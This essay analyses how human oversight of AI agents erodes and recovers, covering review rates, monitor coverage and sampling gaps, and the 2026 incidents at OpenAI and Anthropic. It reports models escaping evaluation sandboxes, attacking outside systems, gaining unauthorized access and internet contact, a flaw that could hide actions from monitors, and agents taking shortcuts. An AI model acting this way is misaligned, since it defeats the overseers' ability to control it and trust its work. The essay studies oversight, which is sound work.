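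If the cuts continue, the record also reflects a safer system than the one now in use. Suppose the risk of an accident in each round is 5% multiplied by the share of review that the company has given up. If that risk reaches 2% by the tenth round, it might average only 1.2% over all ten, because the company had cut less review in the earlier rounds. Nearly nine in ten such companies would complete the ten rounds without an accident.

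### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes rather than warnings and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish this felt risk from the risk that the statistics imply. In one experiment, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, so the researchers could isolate its effect.

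*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the work to hurricanes and to an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimated later danger and took more risks. Schneier (2015) shared this result with readers interested in computer security in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. However, a near miss can also prompt people to act, depending on how they interpret it. For example, an engineer who reads that the backup ring held will probably draw a different conclusion from one who reads that the primary ring failed.

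The 2012 experiments extend the earlier ones but aren't an independent replication, since two of the three researchers worked on both. Much of this research also relies on written scenarios or asks participants to make a single choice, while the people at NASA argued over the same joint for years.

### Unchecked AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. He considers the models unreliable, so he wants security controls outside them to limit what they can do. One of the dangers is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to follow.

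According to daily.dev's summary of the essay, Rehberger cites Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which warn about such attacks but sell agents anyway under competitive pressure. He argues that companies mistake the absence of successful attacks for security. Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

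The warnings show that the companies know about the danger, but not that anyone's standard has slipped. A company that publishes a warning and sells the product anyway may be taking a deliberate risk, which is closer to the account of Challenger that Vaughan rejected. To demonstrate normalization, a researcher would need to identify the company's earlier standard, find the signs that agents were failing to meet it, and show that staff relaxed the standard in response. Falling review figures, users who approve requests out of habit, or a revised safety policy could each support such a case, but each could also have another explanation.

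One of these explanations is that the agents have earned more trust. The best way to check is to ask whether that trust rests on a test the agents could have failed. Vercel's trial was such a test because it had preset stopping conditions. None of its 671 unreviewed low-risk changes was reverted. If reverts are a fair measure of faults, this result rules out a fault rate above about 0.45% with 95% confidence. After only twenty clean rounds, a company could rule out only fault rates above 14% with the same confidence.

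Even 671 changes are too few to show much about rare disasters. If one change in 5,000 were catastrophic, there would still be an 87% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 671 changes. Vercel's result therefore justifies trust in routine changes to its own code, but not in an agent that could do enormous harm with a single error.

When the erosion in April 1985 far exceeded the calculated maximum, NASA found an explanation and kept flying. Similarly, a company's trust in its agents no longer depends on the evidence if it raises its limit on errors once they exceed it, or if it extends their freedom to conditions in which nobody has tested them. Challenger launched on its last flight with a joint at 31°F, though the coldest at any previous launch had been 53°F.

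### Cases chosen because of a disaster

On the night before the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the earlier flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. Among all earlier flights, heat had damaged the O-rings on all four at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

Case studies of disasters can't show how often slipping safety standards lead to disaster, because they leave out the companies that avoided one. Suppose 100 companies relax their standards in the same way, with a 2% risk of an accident in each of twenty rounds. About 33 will have an accident, and investigators will find slipping standards at all of them. Nobody will investigate the other 67, or write about a company that noticed the drift early and reversed it. The 33 reports also can't show whether drift makes accidents more likely, because they would look the same if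 companies with stable standards had just as many.

Vaughan herself warns that hindsight draws attention to whatever preceded the harm and away from the mistakes people avoided, and she notes that researchers know less about organisations that reversed a slide. In *History As Cause* (2003), she and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern as in the Challenger case before NASA lost a second shuttle, but that case also came to their attention through a disaster. The Challenger study can establish how the process works, because the memos and review papers record the engineers' reasoning before anyone knew the outcome. To learn how common the process is, researchers would have to select companies when those companies first cut review, then follow all of them regardless of outcome.

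### Restoring a norm

A norm can in principle come back faster than a skill, because managers can order people to follow it. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint with a single decision, but he then waived it just as easily.

A lost skill is also easier to notice than a lowered standard, because a reviewer who has lost a skill will miss errors planted as a test. Someone who works to a lower standard may feel that nothing is missing. Vaughan describes how newcomers who object to a practice often give way once colleagues explain the reasons for it. Raising the standard again also means admitting that earlier decisions were wrong, which is hard for people who have defended them in public.

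A reviewer can relearn a skill alone, but restoring a norm takes the cooperation of other reviewers. A reviewer who spends an hour on each change while everyone else spends a minute will seem slow, however careful the work. Outside pressure can have the same effect on a whole organisation. After the second shuttle disaster, NASA wanted to transform its culture within 36 months. Its contractor planned to train managers to listen and engineers to speak up, but Vaughan objects that this left schedule pressure and the distribution of power unchanged.

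A norm is easier to restore when the original standard was written down, because people can compare today's practice with that standard and not just with last year's practice. Rasmussen recommends making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting people practise near it, since he expects any extra safety margin to wear away under pressure. Restoring a norm is also easier while some people who worked to the old standard are still there. Once they have left, a company has to train new reviewers and persuade them to follow a standard that none of their colleagues has worked to.

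## How much human review remains over deployed agents

Outsiders can't easily observe the skills and norms inside a company, but a few organisations have published figures on how much of their agents' work people still check. Pistillo and colleagues collected the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about the agents they use internally. The Decoder and Blockchain News summarised a study Anthropic published in February 2026 on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. The table lists these figures alongside the review rate at the software company that He and colleagues followed. A trajectory or transcript is the record of what an agent did in one task or session, and a turn is the agent's work between two user messages.

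| Measure | Out of | Date | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories escalated for review | OpenAI's internal coding trajectories | March 2026 | 0.001–0.01% | OpenAI, calculated by Pistillo and colleagues |
| Transcripts that safety researchers read | Transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform | August and September 2026 | 0.00005–0.0001% | Anthropic, calculated by Pistillo and colleagues |
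| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | Claude Code sessions | February 2026 | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | Anthropic |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | Claude Code turns | February 2026 | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | Anthropic |
| Changes that at least one person reviews | Pull requests at one software company | January 2024 to April 2026 | Fell from 89% to 68% | He and colleagues |

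### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts its agents produce, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated the number from how many are flagged. The company's automated monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them. The calculation combines figures from two Anthropic reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents between the two reports, so the result is more reliable as an order of magnitude than as an exact rate.

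OpenAI's rate is at least ten times higher, but this doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful. The two companies may divide their agents' work into records differently, and OpenAI's figure counts cases sent for review while Anthropic's counts cases that people read.

Both figures also cover only dedicated safety review and leave out checking by the engineers who work with the agents every day. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists informal monitoring during ordinary use as a separate safeguard. By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, but by the company's definition a person still supervises that work and approves the result. Pistillo and colleagues' claim that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity therefore holds for safety review, but not necessarily for all human checking.

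Everyday checking may be getting less thorough too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can approve work without understanding it. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. This is one person's account, and neither company has published a rate for ordinary review.

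The share of agents' output that people review can also fall without anyone checking less, as it did at He and colleagues' company. If a team keeps reading 50 transcripts a week while the agents' output doubles, the share halves.

### When monitors choose what people read

Suppose a company's agents produce 100 million transcripts a week, and 100 of them contain something serious. Staff who read 50 at random would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding one of the 100. If automated monitors instead flag 80 of the 100, and a second filter puts 40 of those among the 50 transcripts that staff read, then staff see 40% of the serious cases while reading 0.00005% of the transcripts.

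The share that people read therefore says little about how well the whole system works. The share of serious cases that it catches is

coverage × monitor's catch rate × share that survives the filter × reader's catch rate.

In the example, the monitors cover all of the work and catch 80% of serious cases, and the filter keeps half of those. If the monitors covered only half of the work, and readers recognised 90% of the serious cases they saw, the system would catch 18% of serious cases. An outsider would need all four numbers to judge whether 50 transcripts a week is enough.

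Coverage is the best documented of the four. The blog rud.is (2026) lists the rates from Anthropic's August risk report. One monitor reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt.

| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
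| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling is much more likely to catch repeated behaviour than a single act. A monitor that samples 0.2% of transcripts will almost certainly miss one harmful act, but if an agent does the same thing in 1,000 transcripts, the monitor has about an 86% chance of sampling at least one of them.

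Gaps in coverage can also last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, in traffic from about 50,000 contractors. A setting that stopped the filters from blocking dangerous requests also stopped them from recording those requests. The filters guard against misuse by people and don't monitor agents, but an agent monitor could fail the same way, leaving a company with no flags to review.

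Monitors find some problems only after people know what to look for. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that a model had had internet access during an evaluation in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of similar access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. No human team could have searched that many. But Anthropic had not begun reviewing its evaluation transcripts until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress. When that review began, the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by the time of the letter was about three months old.

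It is harder to establish what share of failures the monitor catches. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent trajectories to test the monitors that approve actions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor may share blind spots with the agent it checks, a particular concern when one Claude model monitors another. Agents at OpenAI have also started work with monitoring disabled, so the monitor could not catch any failures that occurred while it was off.

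Much less is known about what happens after a flag. Anthropic's filter removes about 1,999 of every 2,000 flags before a person reads anything. That is sensible if nearly all of them are false alarms, but Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and human review that follow. Reading a random sample of the discarded flags would help only a little. If staff read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all discarded flags were serious, but 1% would still be about 1,000 a week.

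Pistillo and colleagues instead propose planting known faults throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Similarly, US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for human reviewers of AI agents, so the defence that monitors pick the right cases is plausible but unproven.

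Responses to alarms can also be slow. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in alarms could cause longer delays. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to read 5,000, although a company could assign more people in an emergency.

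### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's study found that more experienced users more often let it run without asking, but also interrupted it more often. These findings are compatible because users who have turned approval off can't refuse a bad action when asked, so they have to interrupt instead.

Interruption is a weaker check because it depends on the user watching, and the agent may finish the harmful step before the user notices. According to jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Users interrupted 9% of turns, and it is unclear whether they watched the other 91% and were satisfied or were doing something else.

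The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't necessarily show people changing their habits. Those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and more cautious users may have given up earlier. Anthropic adds, in text that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, that some users may be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. For them, fewer approvals would reflect a preference they always had.

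Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is consistent with the agent making fewer mistakes, but also with staff no longer noticing them.

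### Code review with twice the work

Data from He and colleagues show more clearly what happened to human review. Their panel covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to check, and those changes were longer.

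The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. By rough arithmetic, the company's total number of changes with a written comment rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review, which covered a shrinking share of the output.

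The usual measures of quality hardly moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as nearly flat, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the lost review was unnecessary. The merge rate can stay high because reviewers have become more lenient. The number of reverts per developer also rose by a factor of about 1.4, and their share fell only because the number of other pull requests grew faster.

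Studies of open-source software have found mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little past involvement in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments on average than human ones.

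These results need not conflict. The first study covers people working with AI and the second covers agents' own pull requests, and a few long discussions can raise an average even if most changes get no comment. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that human review comments per line of code had fallen as output grew. More code can lower that rate even if people write as many comments as before.

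### What overseers do in practice

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, describes what reviewing an agent involves, which a count of reviews can't show. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks like running an analysis or drawing a plot. The scientists set the task and its conditions beforehand and don't watch the agents work. Afterward, they examine the outputs, logs and failures to reconstruct what happened.

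An agent sometimes appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A reviewer who looked only at the final plot could have approved the work, and that approval would count as a review in most of the statistics above. Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it.

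The laboratory probably shows oversight at its most careful. Its staff were there to evaluate agents, so they had the time and expertise to investigate a suspicious result. A product team with a deadline may lack both. The fieldwork is good evidence of how much effort a proper check can take, but not of how many companies do one. Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents are harder to oversee because people become complacent. If so, the number of interventions could fall faster than the number of mistakes.

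### Data that would test for a ratchet

Most of these figures were measured only once. The few that track the same organisation over time show people checking or correcting a smaller share of the work, but competition, heavier workloads and better agents could each cause that decline. None of the figures covers a period when competition or workloads eased or the agents got worse, so they can't show whether oversight would then recover.

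Knowing how many reviewers a company has would help to show whether it has lost the capacity to review or is leaving it unused. At He and colleagues' company, the pool of reviewers grew by half while the review rate fell, so a loss of reviewers can't explain the decline there. OpenAI and Anthropic would need to report how many people are qualified to review their agents, how many have left and how long replacements took to train, because fifty transcripts a week could be a light load for a large team or the most a small team can handle.

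Time per review would show whether people still examine the work they approve. The data from He and colleagues do not distinguish an approval without comments after half an hour of reading from one after ten seconds. A company could record how long each reviewer had a change open, but people also leave changes open while they are away, so it would need to plant faults in a sample of changes and check whether reviewers catch them.

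Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test of capacity: having the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If staff couldn't adequately explain a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Tracking a decline would take hundreds of audits, just as testing reviewers' skill for a decline would take hundreds of planted errors.

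The most useful data would come from times when a model got worse. Suppose a faulty update pushed Claude Code's success rate among Anthropic's staff back to its August 2025 level. If interventions rose from 3.3 to around 5.4 a session, people would have adjusted their oversight to the agent's reliability. If interventions stayed near 3.3 for months after staff knew about the fault, that would be evidence of a ratchet. The comparison would have to use similar tasks, because staff might keep the hardest work away from a faulty agent and so have less to correct.

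## Accidents and the return of oversight

Organisations usually tighten their checks after an accident, so accidents are a natural test of whether oversight can recover. It is harder to tell whether oversight returns to its original level or only to a lower one that people have come to accept.

### A cycle and a ratchet with the same beginning

Suppose a company's oversight starts at 100% and drifts down by 40%, to 60%, before an accident occurs. The company then restores half of what it has lost, and the drift begins again. The long-run result depends on how the company measures the loss. If it measures from the original level, a peak of *P* leads to a low of 0.6*P* and then to a new peak of

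0.6*P* + ½(100 − 0.6*P*) = 50 + 0.3*P*

The peaks settle where the two sides match, at about 71. If the company measures from its last peak instead, the new peak is

0.6*P* + ½(*P* − 0.6*P*) = 0.8*P*

and every recovery stops a fifth below the one before.

| | Low and new peak, aiming at the original level | Low and new peak, aiming at the last peak |
|---|---|---|
| First accident | 60, then 80 | 60, then 80 |
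| Second accident | 48, then 74 | 48, then 64 |
| Third accident | 44, then 72 | 38, then 51 |
| Fourth accident | 43, then 72 | 31, then 41 |

The first company is in a cycle and the second is in a ratchet, but they look identical after one accident. Even two successive drops in peak oversight aren't conclusive, because the first company's peaks also fall for a while before leveling off.

The ratchet also depends on each recovery being incomplete. If a company restored 90% of the oversight it had lost since its last peak, it would slip by only 4% per accident, but after ten accidents it would be down to 66% of its original level. High staff turnover makes a company more likely to aim for its last peak rather than the original level, through the shifting baseline that Pauly described.

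### NASA and financial regulation

After losing the shuttle Challenger, NASA stopped shuttle flights for 32 months and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of a second shuttle and its crew of seven in 2003, described how NASA then reduced its oversight. In 1995 a panel led by Christopher Kraft, a former director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, called the shuttle a mature system and recommended running it with much less NASA oversight. The following year NASA handed most of the daily work to a single contractor. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce, including contractors, shrank from 30,091 to 17,462. The new safety office had little authority over the shuttle programme, which still funded many safety staff.

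A near miss in July 1999 interrupted the decline. A short circuit during a launch knocked out two engine controllers, and backups took over. NASA grounded the fleet for inspections and later that year ended its planned staff cuts. But the board concluded that by 2003 several practices from before Challenger had returned, including a silent safety programme and pressure to keep to the schedule.

Oversight returned after Challenger, and on paper it was stronger than before, but within a decade NASA was cutting it again. This fits a cycle better than a permanent loss. We can't tell whether later peaks in oversight would have been lower, because NASA retired the shuttle in 2011.

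The law professor John Coffee describes a similar pattern in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), which he calls the "regulatory sine curve". After a financial crisis, angry investors and voters push politicians to pass strict rules. Their interest then fades because each has little at stake, while the financial industry stays organised and keeps lobbying to weaken the rules. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, required outside auditors to vouch for companies' internal financial controls. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, itself a response to a crisis, permanently exempted smaller companies from this requirement.

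Larger companies still have to comply, so the rules were only partly rolled back. Coffee was replying in part to Roberta Romano, another law professor, who argues that laws passed in a crisis are often badly designed and hard to repeal. If she is right, some rules get stricter after a crisis and stay that way. Human review inside a company is easier to end, since a manager can usually do so without asking a legislature.

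Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that organisations focus on safety after a serious error, then gradually shift their attention back to other goals. Oversight restored after an accident could therefore decline again even at a company with no rivals, so a second decline isn't by itself evidence of a race.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

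In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. In September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. Both companies responded by stopping some work, including reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's August account and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The restart date for OpenAI's largest run comes from its September post *Path to Astra*.

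| Company and incident | Work paused | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | One by one, with some still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI, July | RL training of its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, July | Its largest planned RL run | 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 1 October, after 11 days |
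| Anthropic, July | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, July | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks |

In a post on 20 July, OpenAI described an earlier interruption, when it decided to pause internal use of a new model and rebuild the safeguards around it.

### What OpenAI added

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their RL training, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. In August, it began requiring monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools involving models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for any tool use by Astra, a stronger model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators.

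If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) described this as an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI, the teams decide whether to pause.

The September incident soon tested the new arrangements. A model in training used a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. The model's isolation had failed, but OpenAI says that its monitor caught the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

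OpenAI then cut this training off from the internet and had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their isolated environments, and the company fixed these flaws before resuming training. In October, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

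In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that checks whether each research job still has permission to run. Every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Once a person or monitor decides to stop a job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. Control Room doesn't shorten the time it takes to decide, so a faster shutdown might have saved very little time in the earlier case where OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a run that a person was already reviewing.

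EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. The company therefore had more monitoring and a greater ability to stop agents than before July, and it had kept expanding its monitoring for four months. OpenAI's August post gives no figure for how much of the agents' work people read, so we cannot tell whether human checking also rose. More monitoring could even make each human check shallower if the same number of staff have to handle more alarms.

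The new checks also differ in how likely a company would be to keep them during a race. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, so a company that needed computing power could free some up by monitoring less. It could not recover the money already spent on building Control Room. Isolation slows research for as long as it is in place, and it protects less once training ends. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI staff can give models in internal use access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. The article says the company then relies more on monitoring and on the models' own behaviour.

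### What Anthropic added

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally only used software to check a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now uses a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks any attempt it detects, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside evaluators to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to stop any run that goes beyond its agreed scope.

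Some RL environments were still paused at the end of August, awaiting manual review by staff. This is the most direct evidence that either company added human checking, although the review covered training tasks, not an agent's everyday work. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and added tests for it, including a task with no permitted solution.

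Anthropic had already tightened its review once that year, before any of these incidents became public. By spring it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and people had to decide every flagged case. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and returned those to use only after they were repaired. But reviewers later dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

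The April freeze shows that a company can restore checks in response to its own warning signs, without waiting for a public accident. It also shows that a better process can still fail if the people who handle flags dismiss them too quickly. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

The company's larger security effort was designed to be temporary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before going back. Most teams had met them by early summer. The improvements they made may outlast the reassignment.

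Outsiders learned of Anthropic's pauses late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which was slowing down, with Anthropic, which said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed its safeguards. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused work too. A delay like this in detecting what a company has done can postpone the recovery of oversight as well as punishment for reducing it.

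On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. Smaller research projects continued.

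Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when pretraining starts. The objection is fair, but the post also notes that Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay itself does not add lasting review capacity, though the transferred staff could if they stay.

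### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report about outages at Amazon's online shop. According to the report, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This would be a clear example of an accident restoring human review, but Amazon says the claim is false and that it updated its guidance without adding an approval requirement. It also says that none of the outages involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

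Other documents suggest that something changed at Amazon. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal notes, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That could mean extra human review, automated tests or a slower release. The Financial Times reported that an early version of a meeting document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting.

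The evidence supports some additional caution, but not the approval rule. Amazon has not published review rates from before and after the outages, so there is no way to measure any change or tell how long it lasted. If Amazon's account of the cause is correct, a rule limited to AI-written code would also not have covered the problem.

### Why the 2026 cases can't settle the question

A pause reduces new work, but doesn't by itself raise the share that people check. Suppose agents produce 1,000 transcripts a week and staff read 100 of them, or 10%. If the agents stop for two weeks and staff use the time to read older transcripts, the share for the whole year rises only to 10.4%. The weekly share returns to 10% when the agents restart, unless the company has hired reviewers or changed what they do. Product releases also resumed. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*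 (2026) reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

The checks added in August had lasted about four months by early December. By comparison, Kraft's panel reported nine years after Challenger, and the exemption for small companies came eight years after Sarbanes-Oxley. AI companies may change course much faster, but four months under close public attention is a weak test of whether they will keep the checks once that attention fades. OpenAI's two incidents also don't count as two cycles, because they were only about ten weeks apart and its monitoring was expanding during that time.

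A better test would start with a written record of each company's checks in late 2026. Researchers could then measure review rates, staffing and review times every few months, including during quiet periods. After the next accident, they could see whether the company aimed for the level of oversight it had before July, the level it had in late 2026 or the level it had drifted to since.

Recovery through accidents also depends on the accidents not doing irreversible harm. If each accident that prompts a company to restore oversight has a 5% chance of doing such harm, the chance of getting through ten without it is only 60%. This applies equally to a company in a cycle and one in a ratchet. The company in a cycle has more oversight on average, but its oversight is still near 43% for part of every cycle, and it relies on an accident to learn that oversight has fallen too far.

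## Companies that reversed AI automation

A company can also bring people back without an accident, because the AI did the work badly or customers wanted to talk to a person. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company. In February 2024, Klarna announced that a chatbot had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 agents. Fifteen months later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". He said Klarna would hire again so that customers could always reach a person.

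Klarna's hiring pilot had only two agents, both working remotely, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the Bloomberg interview. Siemiatkowski wanted such agents to eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" at outside firms Klarna already used. So people had never stopped answering Klarna's customers, and the new agents would mainly replace other people rather than the chatbot. A spokesperson told CX Dive that Klarna was looking for students, professionals and entrepreneurs, which suggests it wasn't trying to rehire its former staff. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes another spokesperson, who said that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still didn't replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance agents.

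Klarna then automated further. By November 2025, the company said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, CX Dive reported. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen by 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million, but its active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user had fallen by about 10%. In early 2026, Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

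It is unclear how badly Klarna's chatbot had failed. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the chatbot couldn't handle complicated questions. But Klarna said customer satisfaction had not dropped.

### A cancelled cut and a short trial

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its AI-related job cuts within weeks. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, the bank told the Finance Sector Union in July 2025 that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that it planned to replace with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff said their workload was rising, and the union took the case to a workplace tribunal, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The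 union also told Information Age that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls.

In August, the bank admitted an "error" and let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role and taking redundancy. This is the most complete reversal of these cases, since everyone affected could stay. But the bank had only just announced the cut, so it didn't have to find or train anyone.

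The bank also kept automating. By May 2026, its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee. In July, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who answered the bank's online chats had lost their jobs at Nutun, a contractor in Johannesburg, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The union that fought for the 45 jobs represents workers in Australia, which may help explain why the bank reversed only the smaller cut. By the union's count, the bank cut more than 1,000 jobs of its own during 2026, although the bank told Information Age that over 500 of these people had moved to other roles. Not all of these cuts were due to automation. The union said automation had affected only six of the roughly 120 jobs cut in an April round, according to The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*.

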